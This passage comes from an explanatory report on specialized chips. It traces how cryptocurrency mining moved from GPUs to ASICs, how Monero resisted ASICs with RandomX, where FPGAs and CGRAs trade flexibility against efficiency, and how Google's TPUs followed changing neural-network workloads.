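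The first ASICs were cheap to develop. Three people founded ASICMiner in early July 2012 and raised about $160,000 online. They settled the chip's specifications by late September and had machines mining by mid-February 2013, about seven months after they started. Their chip used 130-nanometre technology, much older than the AMD card's 28-nanometre technology, but needed only a fortieth of the card's energy per guess. With a gain this large, a specialized chip can repay its design cost even when its maker can afford only outdated manufacturing.

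After that, ASICs competed with other ASICs. In the 2019 talk *ASIC design for mining*, David Vorick, who ran the mining-chip company Obelisk, estimates that people who route a chip's wires by hand do two to five times better than automatic tools. Hand routing takes six to twelve months even for a simple chip. That effort can be justified for SHA-256, which stays the same, but a GPU maker can't take that long because its customers' needs change. Designers have also found small savings in the calculation itself. For example, a chip can usually stop checking a guess after 121 of its 128 rounds, because the outcome is clear by then.

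Hand design could even improve efficiency more than a newer generation of transistors. In mid-2013 the company BitFury released a 55-nanometre chip that used 0.8 joules per billion guesses. Two competitors, HashFast and CoinTerra, followed months later with 28-nanometre chips that used more than 1.1 joules for the same work, and both companies went out of business.

### A new task every few months

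Anyone who controls more than half of a cryptocurrency's mining power can rewrite recent transactions and spend the same money twice. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) describes how Bitcoin's specialized chips led to large mining farms, with a handful of organizations controlling much of the network. Monero's developers wanted people to be able to mine on ordinary computers so that control would stay spread out.

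In March 2018 Bitmain announced the Antminer X3, an ASIC for Monero. CriptoNoticias says it had ten times the computing power of competing machines. On 6 April Monero switched to a modified hash function that the X3 could not compute. TweakTown's *Monero hard fork successful, miners rejoice* reports that the network's total mining power then dropped sharply, which suggests that ASICs had already been mining in secret.

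The developers planned to repeat this twice a year. They changed the function again on 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019, then replaced it with a very different one, RandomX, on 30 November 2019. The three versions before RandomX lasted 195, 142 and 266 days.

A new chip takes about as long to develop. Vorick estimates that designing a simple one takes two to three months, that manufacturing it with 16-nanometre technology takes another 75 to 100 days, and that a streamlined project at 14 nanometres takes at least six months in all. If a specialized chip takes six months to redesign and then works 10 times as fast as a general one, its task must last more than 6.7 months, or about 203 days, for it to do more work in total. The first two versions of the task were shorter than that, and the third lasted two months longer.

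Vorick says that a company that already has a similar design can adapt it in as little as two weeks, which brings the total down to roughly 90 to 115 days. Such a company could have mined for at least a month before each change, although it might have had to pay for new masks, the patterned glass plates a factory uses to make chips. A set for a 14- or 16-nanometre chip cost $3 million to $5 million.

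### Vorick's objection

Designers can also prepare for changes they can't predict in detail. In 2018 Vorick argued that many people did not realize flexible ASICs were possible, according to Mason's report for the cryptocurrency Dash. Such a chip could use fixed circuits for the parts likely to survive a change and programmable ones for the rest. Coin Insider's *Cryptocurrency needs a hardware revolution to fight mining centralization* quotes Vorick's guess that Monero would face another round of secret ASICs, more flexible than the first and built to keep working after its twice-yearly changes.

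Monero's mining power fell sharply again after the change of March 2019, so specialized chips had probably returned by then. In the 2019 talk, Vorick said that at least two flexible mining chips were in development that would outperform GPUs and keep up with a change every six months. Vorick expected frequent changes to remain effective for one more year, or two at most.

Vorick sold mining ASICs, so he had an interest in persuading people that resisting them was pointless. But Riccardo Spagni, a lead developer of Monero, also conceded to CoinDesk (2018) that "ultimately ASIC resistance is futile", though he wanted to keep resisting until ASICs were as common as USB drives.

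Frequent changes also burden the people they are meant to protect, because everyone who uses the currency has to install new software on time and each change can introduce errors. When a change makes mining machines useless, the loss tends to fall on whoever owns them at the time. Vorick estimated that Bitmain spent less than $10 million to bring one ASIC to market, and argued that a manufacturer selling to the public has less to lose from a change than its customers do.

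General-purpose hardware also makes a small currency easier to attack. GPU owners can rent out their machines through marketplaces such as NiceHash to mine whatever pays best, so an attacker can rent enough of them for a few hours to overpower a small network. ASICs built for one hash function give an attacker fewer machines to choose from, and the owners of those machines lose money if the currency collapses.

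### How RandomX works

RandomX changes the mining task by requiring a new program for every guess, so a miner needs a chip that can run programs. The RandomX design document starts from the observation that a CPU accepts both data and a program, whereas an ordinary hash function varies only the data. A programmer known as tevador published the first draft on 1 November 2018, describing it as an experimental method based on running random code (tevador, 2018, *RandomX*). RandomX reached the Monero network 13 months later.

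One guess works as follows:

1. The miner prepares a table of about 2 gigabytes, using a key from an earlier block. The key changes about every 2.8 days. The table is too large to fit on a chip at a reasonable price, so every miner needs ordinary memory chips.
2. The miner hashes the block header, including the inserted number, and uses the output to fill a 2-megabyte scratchpad. This is small enough for a CPU's cache.
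3. The scratchpad's contents lead to a program of 256 random instructions. The format has no grammar to violate, because any eight bytes form a valid instruction.
4. The CPU translates the program into its own instructions and runs it 2,048 times in a row. The program adds, multiplies, divides, takes square roots, reads and writes the scratchpad, and occasionally jumps back. On each pass, the CPU also reads from the large table.
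5. The result determines the next program. After eight programs, the miner hashes the scratchpad and the final values into one number and compares it with the target.

On one core of a Ryzen 7 1700, a desktop CPU from 2017, a guess takes 1.6 milliseconds and runs eight different programs, so the core runs 5,000 programs a second. An FPGA can't load a new circuit for each program, because loading one typically takes tens of seconds, according to the RandomX project's introduction. A large FPGA could imitate a CPU instead, but it would be much less efficient than a real one.

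The chain of eight programs is meant to keep designers from gaining an advantage by leaving out circuits. Suppose a simplified chip can run only 75% of programs but runs those 50% faster than a CPU. If each guess took a single program, the chip could skip the programs it can't run and make guesses 50% faster than the CPU. With eight programs in a row, there is no way to tell whether the chip can run the later ones until it has run the earlier ones, so it has to abandon most chains partway. It runs an average of 27 programs per completed guess, while a CPU runs eight, so its overall speed is 1.5 × 8/27, or 44% of the CPU's.

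RandomX also benefits from the circuits that make CPUs so wasteful on simple tasks. Its designers simulated ten versions of a CPU. The simplest took 293 clock cycles to run the 256 instructions once. The most elaborate took 64 cycles; it could start several instructions at once, reorder them, and continue past a branch before its outcome was known.

### A specialist that resembles a CPU

The programs change thousands of times a second, but the rules for generating them and the proportion of each instruction stay the same. A designer can specialize a chip for those rules and proportions. X41 D-Sec's *RandomX Audit* (2019) identified this weakness five months before the launch.

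In RandomX, 99.6% of branches go the same way, so a mining chip can assume they always do and leave out a CPU's branch-prediction circuits. It also needs almost no scheduling circuits, because each program runs 2,048 times and software can work out the schedule once beforehand. X41 D-Sec, which audited RandomX, wrote a test program that packed the instructions into less than a third as many steps. A mining chip can also leave out the parts that let a CPU run an operating system. X41 D-Sec concluded that a small team of experienced engineers could build such a chip, but did not work out how many chips would have to be made for the project to pay off.

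Quarkslab, in another audit, found no significant way to speed up the algorithm. That is compatible with X41 D-Sec's finding, because a chip can run the same algorithm with fewer circuits.

Bitmain released the first well-known RandomX machine, the Antminer X5, in September 2023, nearly four years after RandomX's launch. It contains chips based on RISC-V, a free standard for CPU instructions. Bitmain put a successor, the X9, on sale in December 2025 for $5,600, with deliveries planned from July 2026. A seller's page, MillionMiner's *Bitmain Antminer X9 1MH*, says the X9 uses custom RISC-V cores engineered for RandomX. The specialized chip is a kind of CPU, as the designers of RandomX intended.

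The next table compares the two machines' specifications, from D-Central's *Bitmain Antminer X5 vs Bitmain ANTMINER XMR Miner X9*, with CPU measurements from *RandomX v2 testing* by SChernykh, a RandomX developer.

| Device | Guesses per second | Guesses per joule |
|---|---|---|
| Ryzen 9 9950X, desktop CPU at 285 watts | 27,186 | 95 |
| The same CPU limited to 100 watts | 19,912 | 199 |
| Ryzen 9 7945HX, laptop CPU | 19,715 | 318 |
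| Antminer X5 | 212,000 | 157 |
| Antminer X9 | 1,000,000 | 405 |

The X5 was less efficient than a good laptop CPU. The X9 is 1.3 times as efficient as the laptop CPU and two to four times as efficient as the desktop CPU. Its real lead is somewhat larger, because the CPU figures leave out memory, fans and power supply losses. If these add 50% to the CPU's power use, the X9 is about twice as efficient as the laptop CPU. This is still far smaller than the 500-fold gain of the first Bitcoin ASIC over a CPU.

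The X9 has a clearer advantage in price. By SChernykh's measurements, 37 of the desktop CPUs would match it, though MillionMiner claims that it replaces 100 to 125 high-end CPUs. The 37 desktop CPUs would cost about $24,000 at their launch price of $649 each, not counting memory and circuit boards.

A smaller market might also explain the small gain, since chip designers put more effort into a task that pays more. In early October 2025, a day's newly issued Monero was worth about 1.3 bitcoins, according to WhatToMine's *Monero (XMR)*, while Bitcoin's miners received about 450 new bitcoins a day. The smaller market probably explains some of the delay and the difference in efficiency. But Bitmain had built the X3 for the same small currency when its hash function was fixed, and that machine had a far larger lead. The design of RandomX therefore seems to be the main reason the gain was small.

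When the gain is small, the developers can also change the task less often. With a redesign time of six months, a chip with a 10-fold gain needs its task to last 6.7 months, while a chip with a 1.3-fold gain needs 26 months. Monero's earlier changes shortened the life of the task, whereas RandomX mainly reduced the gain, and Monero kept the first version of RandomX for more than six years.

Even so, the X9 worried the developers. Monero's miners made about 5.5 billion guesses a second in early October 2025, less than three months before the X9 went on sale. About 5,500 X9s, costing about $31 million, could match that rate. CoinPro's *Monero Under Pressure* reports that the developers released RandomX 2.0 on 25 March 2026, though it takes effect on Monero only when the network adopts it. In the new version, each program has 384 instructions instead of 256, and the CPU requests data from the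 large table earlier, so it spends less time waiting.

Each guess in the new version takes 53% more operations, but most of the tested CPUs make nearly as many guesses per joule as before because they had spare capacity. It is unclear whether the X9 has spare capacity too. If its energy per operation stays the same, its efficiency will drop to about 265 guesses per joule, slightly below the laptop CPU's 271. Hugo Quinteiro, an expert quoted by CoinPro, expects Bitmain to respond with new optimizations and warns that a permanent cycle of changes would burden the whole network.

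### What a mining chip is worth for anything else

A Bitcoin ASIC is useful for almost nothing except mining Bitcoin. It can mine the few other currencies that share Bitcoin's hash function, but they pay much less in total. It can't run a neural network, and it isn't useful for ordinary SHA-256 work such as checking files, because its circuits take a block header as input and output only winning guesses. Apart from its value as scrap or as a heater, its resale value depends on how much it can still earn from mining.

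A machine can lose that value while still working perfectly. Taylor calculates that, at Bitcoin's average rate of growth up to 2017, a machine earned 57% of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months. Electricity costs then determine when it should be switched off. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, an Antminer S9 uses about 47 cents of electricity a day for each trillion guesses per second, and an S23 Hydro uses less than 5 cents. Once a day's income for that much mining falls below 47 cents, an S9 owner paying this price loses money by keeping the machine on.

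GPUs keep more of their resale value than ASICs because people other than miners want them. When Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, stopped using mining in September 2022, its miners could sell their GPUs to gamers. Owners of Ethereum ASICs could only use them to mine some much smaller currencies.

Owners of Bitcoin ASICs have at least been safe from a change of task, because too few people would accept one. In August 2026 a group of Bitcoin developers and users tried to enforce new rules on what blocks may contain. Nearly all miners rejected the rules, and the group split off with its own version of the ledger. Dashjr's *Draft BIP* describes how the group replaced SHA-256 with BLAKE2b, a hash function that existing Bitcoin ASICs can't compute. But the group set the new chain's starting difficulty for only about 218 trillion guesses a second, according to *Bitcoin BLAKE2B Chain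 Split Changes*. The original network's rate in 2017 was already more than 27,000 times as high. Miners stayed on the original chain, and their machines kept their value.

Many mining companies moved into AI in 2025 and 2026, but they could not use their mining chips for the new work. In November 2025 the Bitcoin miner IREN signed a five-year, $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with computing for AI. To fulfil it, IREN agreed to buy $5.8 billion of NVIDIA GPUs and related equipment, and planned new liquid-cooled buildings to house them. It could reuse its site in Childress, Texas, with its land and 750-megawatt grid connection, and its experience of running large numbers of machines. Grid connections of that size can take years to obtain, so this general-purpose part of the mining business had become more valuable to AI companies than the specialized mining machines.

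## Reconfigurable chips between processors and fixed circuits

Bitcoin miners used FPGAs for only 19 months, but engineers in other fields have used them since 1985. Engineers can reprogram an FPGA for a new task, as they can a CPU, and it does the task in dedicated circuits, as an ASIC does. FPGAs never became the standard compromise between the two because rewirable circuits are larger and slower than fixed ones, and few programmers can design circuits.

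### Lookup tables and programmable wires

As Boutros and Betz explain in *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture* (2023), each basic logic block of an FPGA contains a lookup table, a tiny memory. A table with three inputs has eight cells, one for each combination of inputs, and the inputs select the cell whose content becomes the output. Changing the contents of the cells changes the logic function that the table computes.

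Two such tables can add one column of two binary numbers. They take a digit from each number and any carry from the column to the right, and produce an answer digit and a new carry.

| Digit of first number | Digit of second number | Carry or borrow in | Answer digit | Carry out (adding) | Borrow out (subtracting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
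| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To add 3 and 1 (11 and 01 in binary), the right-hand column looks up 1, 1, 0 and gets the answer digit 0 with a carry of 1. A wire takes the carry to the left-hand column, which looks up 1, 0, 1 and also gets 0 with a carry of 1. The result is 100, or 4. To make the circuit subtract instead, an engineer only has to change four bits in each column's carry table.

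Switches connect the wires, and a stored bit opens or closes each switch. The configuration file contains the bits, often millions, for all the tables and switches. Engineers describe the circuit they want in a special language, and software chooses the blocks and wires. This software step can take hours, but loading the finished file takes seconds.

In a fixed chip, the carry would travel along a short, direct wire. In an FPGA it passes through several switches, which delay it and use energy each time it changes. The FPGA also needs many more wires and switches than any one design uses. Kuon and Rose (2007), in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, calculated that in a model of one commercial FPGA, the lookup tables and the one-bit stores beside them took up 3.4% of the area. Most of the rest was programmable wiring. If an ASIC needed only that 3.4%, it would be 29 times smaller.

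### Measuring the gap

Kuon and Rose then measured the gap directly. They collected circuit designs from public sources and university projects, and used standard design software to turn each into both an FPGA configuration and a complete ASIC layout in 90-nanometre technology. They rejected any design whose two versions differed by more than 5% in the number of one-bit stores, since the software might have produced two different circuits. The speed and power figures come from analysis software, because nobody manufactured the ASICs.

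Not every design used the FPGA's fixed multipliers and memories. The table shows how many times greater the FPGA version's area, delay and power were on average.

| Parts of the FPGA in use | Area | Delay, fastest FPGAs | Delay, slowest FPGAs | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup tables only | 35× | 3.4× | 4.6× | 14× |
| Lookup tables and multipliers | 25× | 3.5× | 4.6× | 12× |
| Lookup tables and memories | 33× | 3.5× | 4.8× | 14× |
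| All three | 18× | 3.0× | 4.1× | 7.1× |

Delay has two columns because manufacturers test FPGAs and sort them by speed, whereas ASIC designers usually plan for the slowest chip they might get. The power figures cover only the power used when signals change, with both versions running at the same clock rate.

The fixed blocks save area and power but hardly any time. They can waste area if they don't fit the task. In one design that multiplied 5-bit numbers, the FPGA's 9-bit multipliers took more room than lookup tables would have.

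The area figures count only the blocks that a design uses. This favours the FPGA, because a buyer pays for the whole chip. However, Kuon and Rose estimate that a design using every block on the FPGA would need only about 4.7 times the area of an ASIC.

In a newer comparison, *You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure*, Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz (2018) implemented three accelerator designs for three image-recognition neural networks. The FPGA versions took 8.7 times the area of the ASIC versions on average, and the ASICs were 2.8 to 6.3 times as fast. Neural networks make heavy use of multipliers and memories, which FPGAs have in fixed form, so these results don't show that FPGAs had caught up since 2007. In the part of the accelerator that did most of the multiplying, the FPGA versions still took 13 to 31 times the area.

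### Microsoft's Catapult project

In 2010 Microsoft began to study FPGAs for its search engine, Bing. It wanted to use them for ranking, which gives each web page a score for a user's query. The ranking software measures thousands of features of the page, such as how often the query's words appear, and combines them in formulas. A trained model then turns the results into a score.

According to Microsoft's *Project Catapult*, the 2012 pilot used 1,632 servers, each with an FPGA. The engineers rewrote more than 30,000 lines of software by hand as circuits and reproduced known bugs so that the scores would match. One copy of the ranking system filled seven FPGAs, with an eighth as a spare. In results published in 2014, each ranking server handled 95% more work within the same response time and used about 10% more power.

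The FPGA card and its network added less than 30% to the lifetime cost of a server, so the pilot delivered at least 1.5 times as much ranking per dollar. Microsoft reports a smaller gain of 50%, before counting the added cost, for 2015, when Bing started using FPGAs in production. If the added cost was still just under 30%, the gain per dollar was only about 15%.

Microsoft considered GPUs, but they are best suited to doing the same calculation on many pieces of data, and Bing had to do thousands of different calculations on one page. A GPU would have needed a batch of pages to work on, and waiting to collect one would have delayed users' results. The servers could also support only a 25-watt card.

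An ASIC would have been more efficient, but Microsoft's engineers expected it to become outdated quickly because the company kept revising its services. The ranking formulas varied so much between models that the engineers did not build circuits for them even on the FPGAs. They configured part of the system as processors, with 60 small cores per chip, and ran the formulas as programs.

Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, faced the same choice for the network cards in its servers. Firestone, Putnam and colleagues (2018), in *Azure Accelerated Networking*, explain that the rules for handling customers' traffic changed every few weeks or months, far faster than Microsoft could redesign an ASIC. An ASIC would arrive one to two years after its specification and then have to last for the server's five-year life, so the specification had to remain adequate for up to seven years. If the chip lacked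 a single necessary function, the traffic would go back through the CPU and lose nearly all the benefit.

Firestone and colleagues, who built the system, estimate that an FPGA for this job is only two to three times as large as an ASIC, because much of a network chip is memory and network connections, which are fixed circuits in an FPGA too. They did not measure the difference. By 2018 more than a million servers had the cards, and the average delay between two customers' machines had fallen from 50 to 17 microseconds. The team averaged fewer than five FPGA developers.

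Microsoft also ran neural networks on its FPGAs in its Brainwave project, but has since moved towards fixed chips for that work. Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200* (2026) describes the company's second custom AI chip, which follows one from 2023. FPGAs remain in the servers for other jobs. Lockwood's *Azure SmartNIC* describes Microsoft's current network card as an FPGA combined with an ordinary processor, and according to Microsoft's documentation, Azure still offloads storage operations to an FPGA. Microsoft is moving towards fixed circuits there too, having announced its own data-processing chip to take over several server functions.

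This division fits the rule about stable and changing workloads, since network rules change often and neural networks keep relying on matrix multiplication. But volume may explain it just as well, because by 2023 Microsoft had enough AI work to spread an ASIC's design cost over many chips.

### Where FPGAs survive

Mobile-phone base stations are a large market for FPGAs, because operators can install a new communication standard without replacing the equipment. FPGAs are also efficient at the signal processing that base stations do. Boutros and Betz compare an FPGA with two programmable signal processors on a simple filter. Using 2% of its blocks, the FPGA processed 510 million samples a second, compared with 1.8 and 3.2 million for the processors. It also processed 8 and 63 times as many samples per unit of energy as the processors.

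Financial traders use FPGAs because they change their algorithms often and need to respond within microseconds. Chip designers use FPGAs to test a planned ASIC before they pay to manufacture it. For example, in *Building an Open CGRA Ecosystem for Agile Innovation* (2025), Juneja, Dangi and colleagues ran a speech detector on an FPGA that imitated their chip.

FPGAs also suit products that sell in small numbers, because the product's maker doesn't have to pay to design a chip. Suppose an ASIC costs $30 million to design, and each FPGA costs $500 more than the ASIC that could replace it. The ASIC is then cheaper only if the maker sells more than 60,000 units.

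### Why GPUs took the middle ground

Programming is the main obstacle to wider use of FPGAs. In *Democratizing Domain-Specific Computing*, Chi, Qiao and colleagues (2022) used a commercial tool to turn ordinary C code for one layer of a neural network into an FPGA circuit. The circuit was 108 times slower than a single CPU core. The tool had used only a sixteenth of the width of the memory connection, kept no data on the chip for reuse, and scheduled all the steps one after another. After the researchers restructured the code and added 28 special instructions for the tool, the circuit ran 89 times as fast as the CPU core. Most programmers lack the hardware engineering knowledge to make these changes.

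GPU programmers also have to think about parallel work and memory, but they can compile and test a change in seconds or minutes, and they have NVIDIA's ready-made libraries. Techzine's *Microsoft's Azure Maia chief on the complex future of AI compute* argues that a lot of promising hardware has failed because it lacked software to rival CUDA.

FPGAs had an advantage when requests came in a few at a time. In figures that Chi and colleagues cite, an Intel FPGA ran certain language and speech networks about nine times as fast as NVIDIA's V100 GPU with batches of three requests. With batches of 256, the GPU was 1.4 times as fast as the FPGA. Companies with many users can usually fill large batches, and training also uses large batches. Even while Microsoft was running Brainwave, it trained its networks on NVIDIA GPUs, according to slides by the company's Eric Chung.

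### Coarse-grained reconfigurable chips

Many programs work on 16-bit or 32-bit numbers and never need to rewire single bits. A coarse-grained reconfigurable array (CGRA) is a grid of small arithmetic units for such numbers, each with a router and a little memory for its settings. To add two 32-bit numbers with the lookup tables above, an FPGA needs 32 pairs of tables with 512 stored bits, plus the settings for the wiring between them. A CGRA needs one unit and a few bits to select addition and its inputs.

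Because CGRAs have so few settings, some can give every unit a new operation in each clock cycle. Others keep one arrangement while a whole loop of the program runs. In either case, software has to decide in advance which unit does each operation and how the numbers reach it.

Wiring is also a bottleneck in CGRAs. In a traditional CGRA, a number moves only one unit per cycle, and the units it passes through may have no capacity left for arithmetic. Juneja and colleagues built a chip, HyCUBE, that lets a number cross several units in one cycle. In their small example, the chip could start a new round of a loop every two cycles instead of every three.

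*A 420 GOPS/W CGRA with a Configurable MAC and Dynamic Truncation* (2026) presents a CGRA that needs about 2.4 picojoules per operation, roughly a hundredth of the energy a complete add instruction takes on the ARM A-15. This comparison overstates the CGRA's advantage, because the design has only been simulated, runs at just 21 megahertz, and saves energy by cutting digits off its results.

Researchers have worked on CGRAs since the 1990s, yet *Nexus Machine* (2025) still calls FPGAs the most successful reconfigurable chips. Renesas and Samsung have developed CGRAs, and SambaNova built one for AI, but Peake's 2026 survey doesn't include reconfigurable designs among the AI chips that have seen real deployment. How widely CGRAs are used depends partly on how they are defined. Juneja and colleagues' classification includes even NVIDIA's tensor cores, as arrays with hardly any reconfiguration.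 FPGAs are also becoming coarser. *FPGA Innovation Research in the Netherlands* (2025) notes that each new generation has more fixed arithmetic blocks.

### How long a change takes

Flexibility therefore comes in degrees. What a chip is called matters less than how long it takes to change its task and how much larger, slower and less energy-efficient that ability makes it. Loading time is a poor measure of how long a change takes, because an FPGA loads a new configuration in seconds but engineers may need weeks or months to design it. An ASIC usually takes more than 18 months from the start of design to the first chip.

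A device can also combine several degrees of flexibility, as Azure's network cards do. When a customer's machine opens a new connection, software on the CPU works out which rules apply to the first packet of data. The FPGA stores the result and handles the remaining packets. Engineers can often change what the FPGA does to a packet by updating a short program it runs, and only an entirely new kind of action requires a new circuit. Doing everything in software would have taken up CPU cores that Microsoft could rent out for up to $900 a year each.

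## Chips built for neural networks

Microsoft ran neural networks on FPGAs before moving towards fixed chips. Google went straight to a fixed chip, the TPU, which it has used since 2015. Google was betting that even in new kinds of network, which researchers invent every few years, most of the computing time would still go to multiplying matrices.

### Why one operation dominates

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, which is a number set during training. It then adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing a negative result with zero.

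Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that all take the same 1,000 inputs. The weights form a table with one column per neuron, and computing the layer means multiplying a row of inputs by that table. If the network processes 200 examples at once, the inputs form a table too. The layer then takes 200 million multiplications but applies the simple function only 200,000 times.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, follow the same pattern. A transformer multiplies each token's numbers by three tables of weights to get a query, a key and a value. It multiplies queries by keys to find how much each token should draw on the others, mixes the values in those proportions, and sends the result through ordinary layers. Peake estimates that training a leading model takes about 10²⁵ multiply-and-add operations, with only small steps such as rescaling in between.

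### How a systolic array works

The TPU's grid of multipliers is called a systolic array, after the heartbeat, because numbers move one cell further at each tick of the clock. For example, a two-by-two grid might hold the weights 1 and 2 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row. Two rows of inputs, first 5 and 6 and then 7 and 8, enter from the left and move right, while running totals move down. The second number of each input row enters one tick after the first, so that it reaches a cell at the same time as the total from the cell above.

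| Tick | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 + 6 × 3 = 23 | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 7 + 8 × 3 = 31 | 10 + 6 × 4 = 34 |
| 4 | | | | 14 + 8 × 4 = 46 |

The answers, 23 and 34 for the first row and 31 and 46 for the second, come out at the bottom. With a longer stream of inputs, all four cells work at every tick. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in every column, so a grid with 256 columns does 256 multiplications for each input it reads.

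### The first TPU

Google had discussed special hardware since 2006, but its data centres had enough spare capacity to run the few suitable programs almost for free. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) describes how this changed in 2013, when Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would force it to double its data centres. The company aimed for ten times the cost-performance of GPUs, and designed, built and installed the TPU in 15 months. The chip handled only inference, which means running a network after training, and Google bought GPUs for the training.

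The team tested six networks that represented 95% of Google's inference work. Two were multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Two were recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and retain information from earlier steps. Two were convolutional networks, in which each neuron receives input from a small neighbourhood, such as a patch of an image. The team compared the chip with an 18-core Intel Haswell CPU and NVIDIA's K80 GPU, both in service in Google's data centres in 2015.

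| Type of network | Share of TPU use, July 2016 | TPU speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons | 61% | 41× and 18.5× | 17× and 60× |
| Recurrent networks | 29% | 3.5× and 1.2× | 8× and 1× |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 40× and 71× | 25× and 26× |

On average across the six networks, weighted by use, the TPU was 29 times as fast as the CPU and 15 times as fast as the GPU. Depending on the averaging method, a whole TPU server did 17 to 34 times as much work per watt as a CPU server and 14 to 16 times as much as a GPU server.

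Part of the gain came from multiplying 8-bit whole numbers and limiting control circuits to 2% of the chip. The TPU also suited services that had to answer quickly. For one network, the developers required 99% of answers within 7 milliseconds. That limit kept the GPU's batches small, so the GPU ran at 37% of its maximum, while the TPU reached 80% of its own.

Google was judging its own chip, and its choice of GPU for the comparison favored the TPU. The team left out NVIDIA's newer Maxwell GPUs because they lacked the required protection against memory errors. According to Peake, Maxwell did about twice as much work per watt as the previous generation. A GPU twice as efficient would still have been far behind the TPU on average.

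The TPU ran the two recurrent networks far below its full speed because they did only 64 and 96 operations for each weight that the chip read from memory. The grid needed about 1,350 to run at full speed, so it mostly waited for data. On one of the networks, the TPU did fewer than 3 trillion operations a second out of a possible 92 trillion, and was no faster than the GPU. In a simulation, giving the TPU the GPU's type of memory roughly tripled its average speed, while a larger grid made it slightly slower. The best grid size depends on the workload, which designers have to predict. For example, one recurrent network used tables of 600 by 600 weights. A 256-by-256 grid covers such a table in nine steps that take 18 microseconds in all. A 512-by-512 grid needs only four steps, but each takes four times as long, for a total of 32 microseconds.

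Researchers outside Google focused on convolutional networks, which were prominent in image competitions but made up only 5% of Google's inference work. All nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading chip-design conference in 2016 dealt with convolutional networks.

### The workload changes

*TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) shows how Google's mix of networks changed over six years. Its 2020 figures come from an earlier Google paper, *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (2021).

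| Type of network | July 2016 (inference) | April 2019 (both) | February 2020 (inference) | October 2022 (training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptrons and recommendation models | 61% | 27% | 25% | 24% |
| Recurrent networks | 29% | 21% | 29% | 2% |
| Convolutional networks | 5% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Transformers | none | 21% | 28% | 57% |

Transformers made up a fifth of the workload within two years of their publication in 2017. According to the 2023 paper, designing, building and installing a new machine of this kind takes two years or more, so the workload can change completely before the machine is running. The paper adds that special circuits for recurrent networks would have been of little use once those networks fell out of favour.

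The table doesn't fully support that last point, because its columns mix inference with training. Recurrent networks had the same 29% share of inference in early 2020 as in 2016, and only their share of training fell to 2%. With a redesign time of two years and a 10-fold gain, a task has to stay fixed for about 2.2 years to justify a new chip. A chip for recurrent inference could have been a success or a waste depending on when work on it began. If begun in mid-2016, it would have had at least three and a half years of steady demand. If begun in 2020, it would have arrived when Google was training hardly any new recurrent networks.

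Individual models change even faster. Google released 43 versions of one recommendation model in five years, about one every six weeks, and the number of weights more than quadrupled. The model ran on all five TPU products of the period. New versions needed new software, but the operation built into the hardware still suited them.

Later TPUs also have circuits for work that the grid does badly. Recommendation models, which choose advertisements and videos, use tables called embeddings to turn a word or a product into a list of numbers. A typical table might have 80,000 rows, one per word, and the model looks up only a few of them at a time. These lookups are scattered memory reads rather than multiplications, so TPUs since 2017 have included small processors called SparseCores to handle them. In TPU v4, SparseCores take up 5% of the chip's area and power and make such models five to seven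 times as fast.

For TPU v4, Google also made the connections between chips reconfigurable. Tiny mirrors redirect beams of light, so users can choose how the machine links its chips for each training job. The optical equipment accounts for less than 5% of the machine's cost. Google had started the design two years before the GPT-3 paper made large language models popular, and the machine turned out to suit them well.

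TPU v4's advantage over GPUs was much smaller than the first TPU's had been in 2015. In standard tests, it was 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as NVIDIA's A100, a GPU of the same year and manufacturing generation, and the A100 used 1.3 to 1.9 times as much power. These tests differ from those in the first TPU paper, so the results aren't directly comparable. But GPUs had also changed since 2015, and the A100 had tensor cores for matrix multiplication, the operation the TPU was built around. Tensor cores multiply in 4-by-4 blocks, so the A100 uses each input 4 times per read, compared with 128 times for TPU v4. Jouppi and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the difference in power use.

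Google now specializes its chips by stage of work instead of type of network. In April 2026, Vahdat, who heads Google's AI infrastructure, introduced two chips in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. TPU 8t, for training, has more arithmetic capacity, and TPU 8i, for inference, has faster memory. Vahdat writes that both can run various workloads. TPU 8i has 384 megabytes of memory on the chip, three times as much as its predecessor. Google chose this size to hold the keys and values that a reasoning model stores for earlier tokens, so a model that stored them differently would not need all of that memory. Google reports 80% more performance per dollar than the previous TPU, but the announcement includes no comparison with NVIDIA's chips.

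In November 2026 Google added its third and fourth TPU systems of the year. TPU 8i Max puts two chips in one package to handle long inputs, and TPU 8tx replaces Google's own CPUs with AMD's (Tom's Hardware, *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*).

### The hardware lottery

Matrix multiplication may have remained central partly because the available chips were good at it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost this lottery for decades, until AlexNet and its forerunners ran on gaming GPUs. Most specialized AI machines of the 1980s were designed for logic programs in languages such as Lisp and suited neural networks poorly. Hooker argues that these machines and languages helped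 keep rule-based AI popular for so long.

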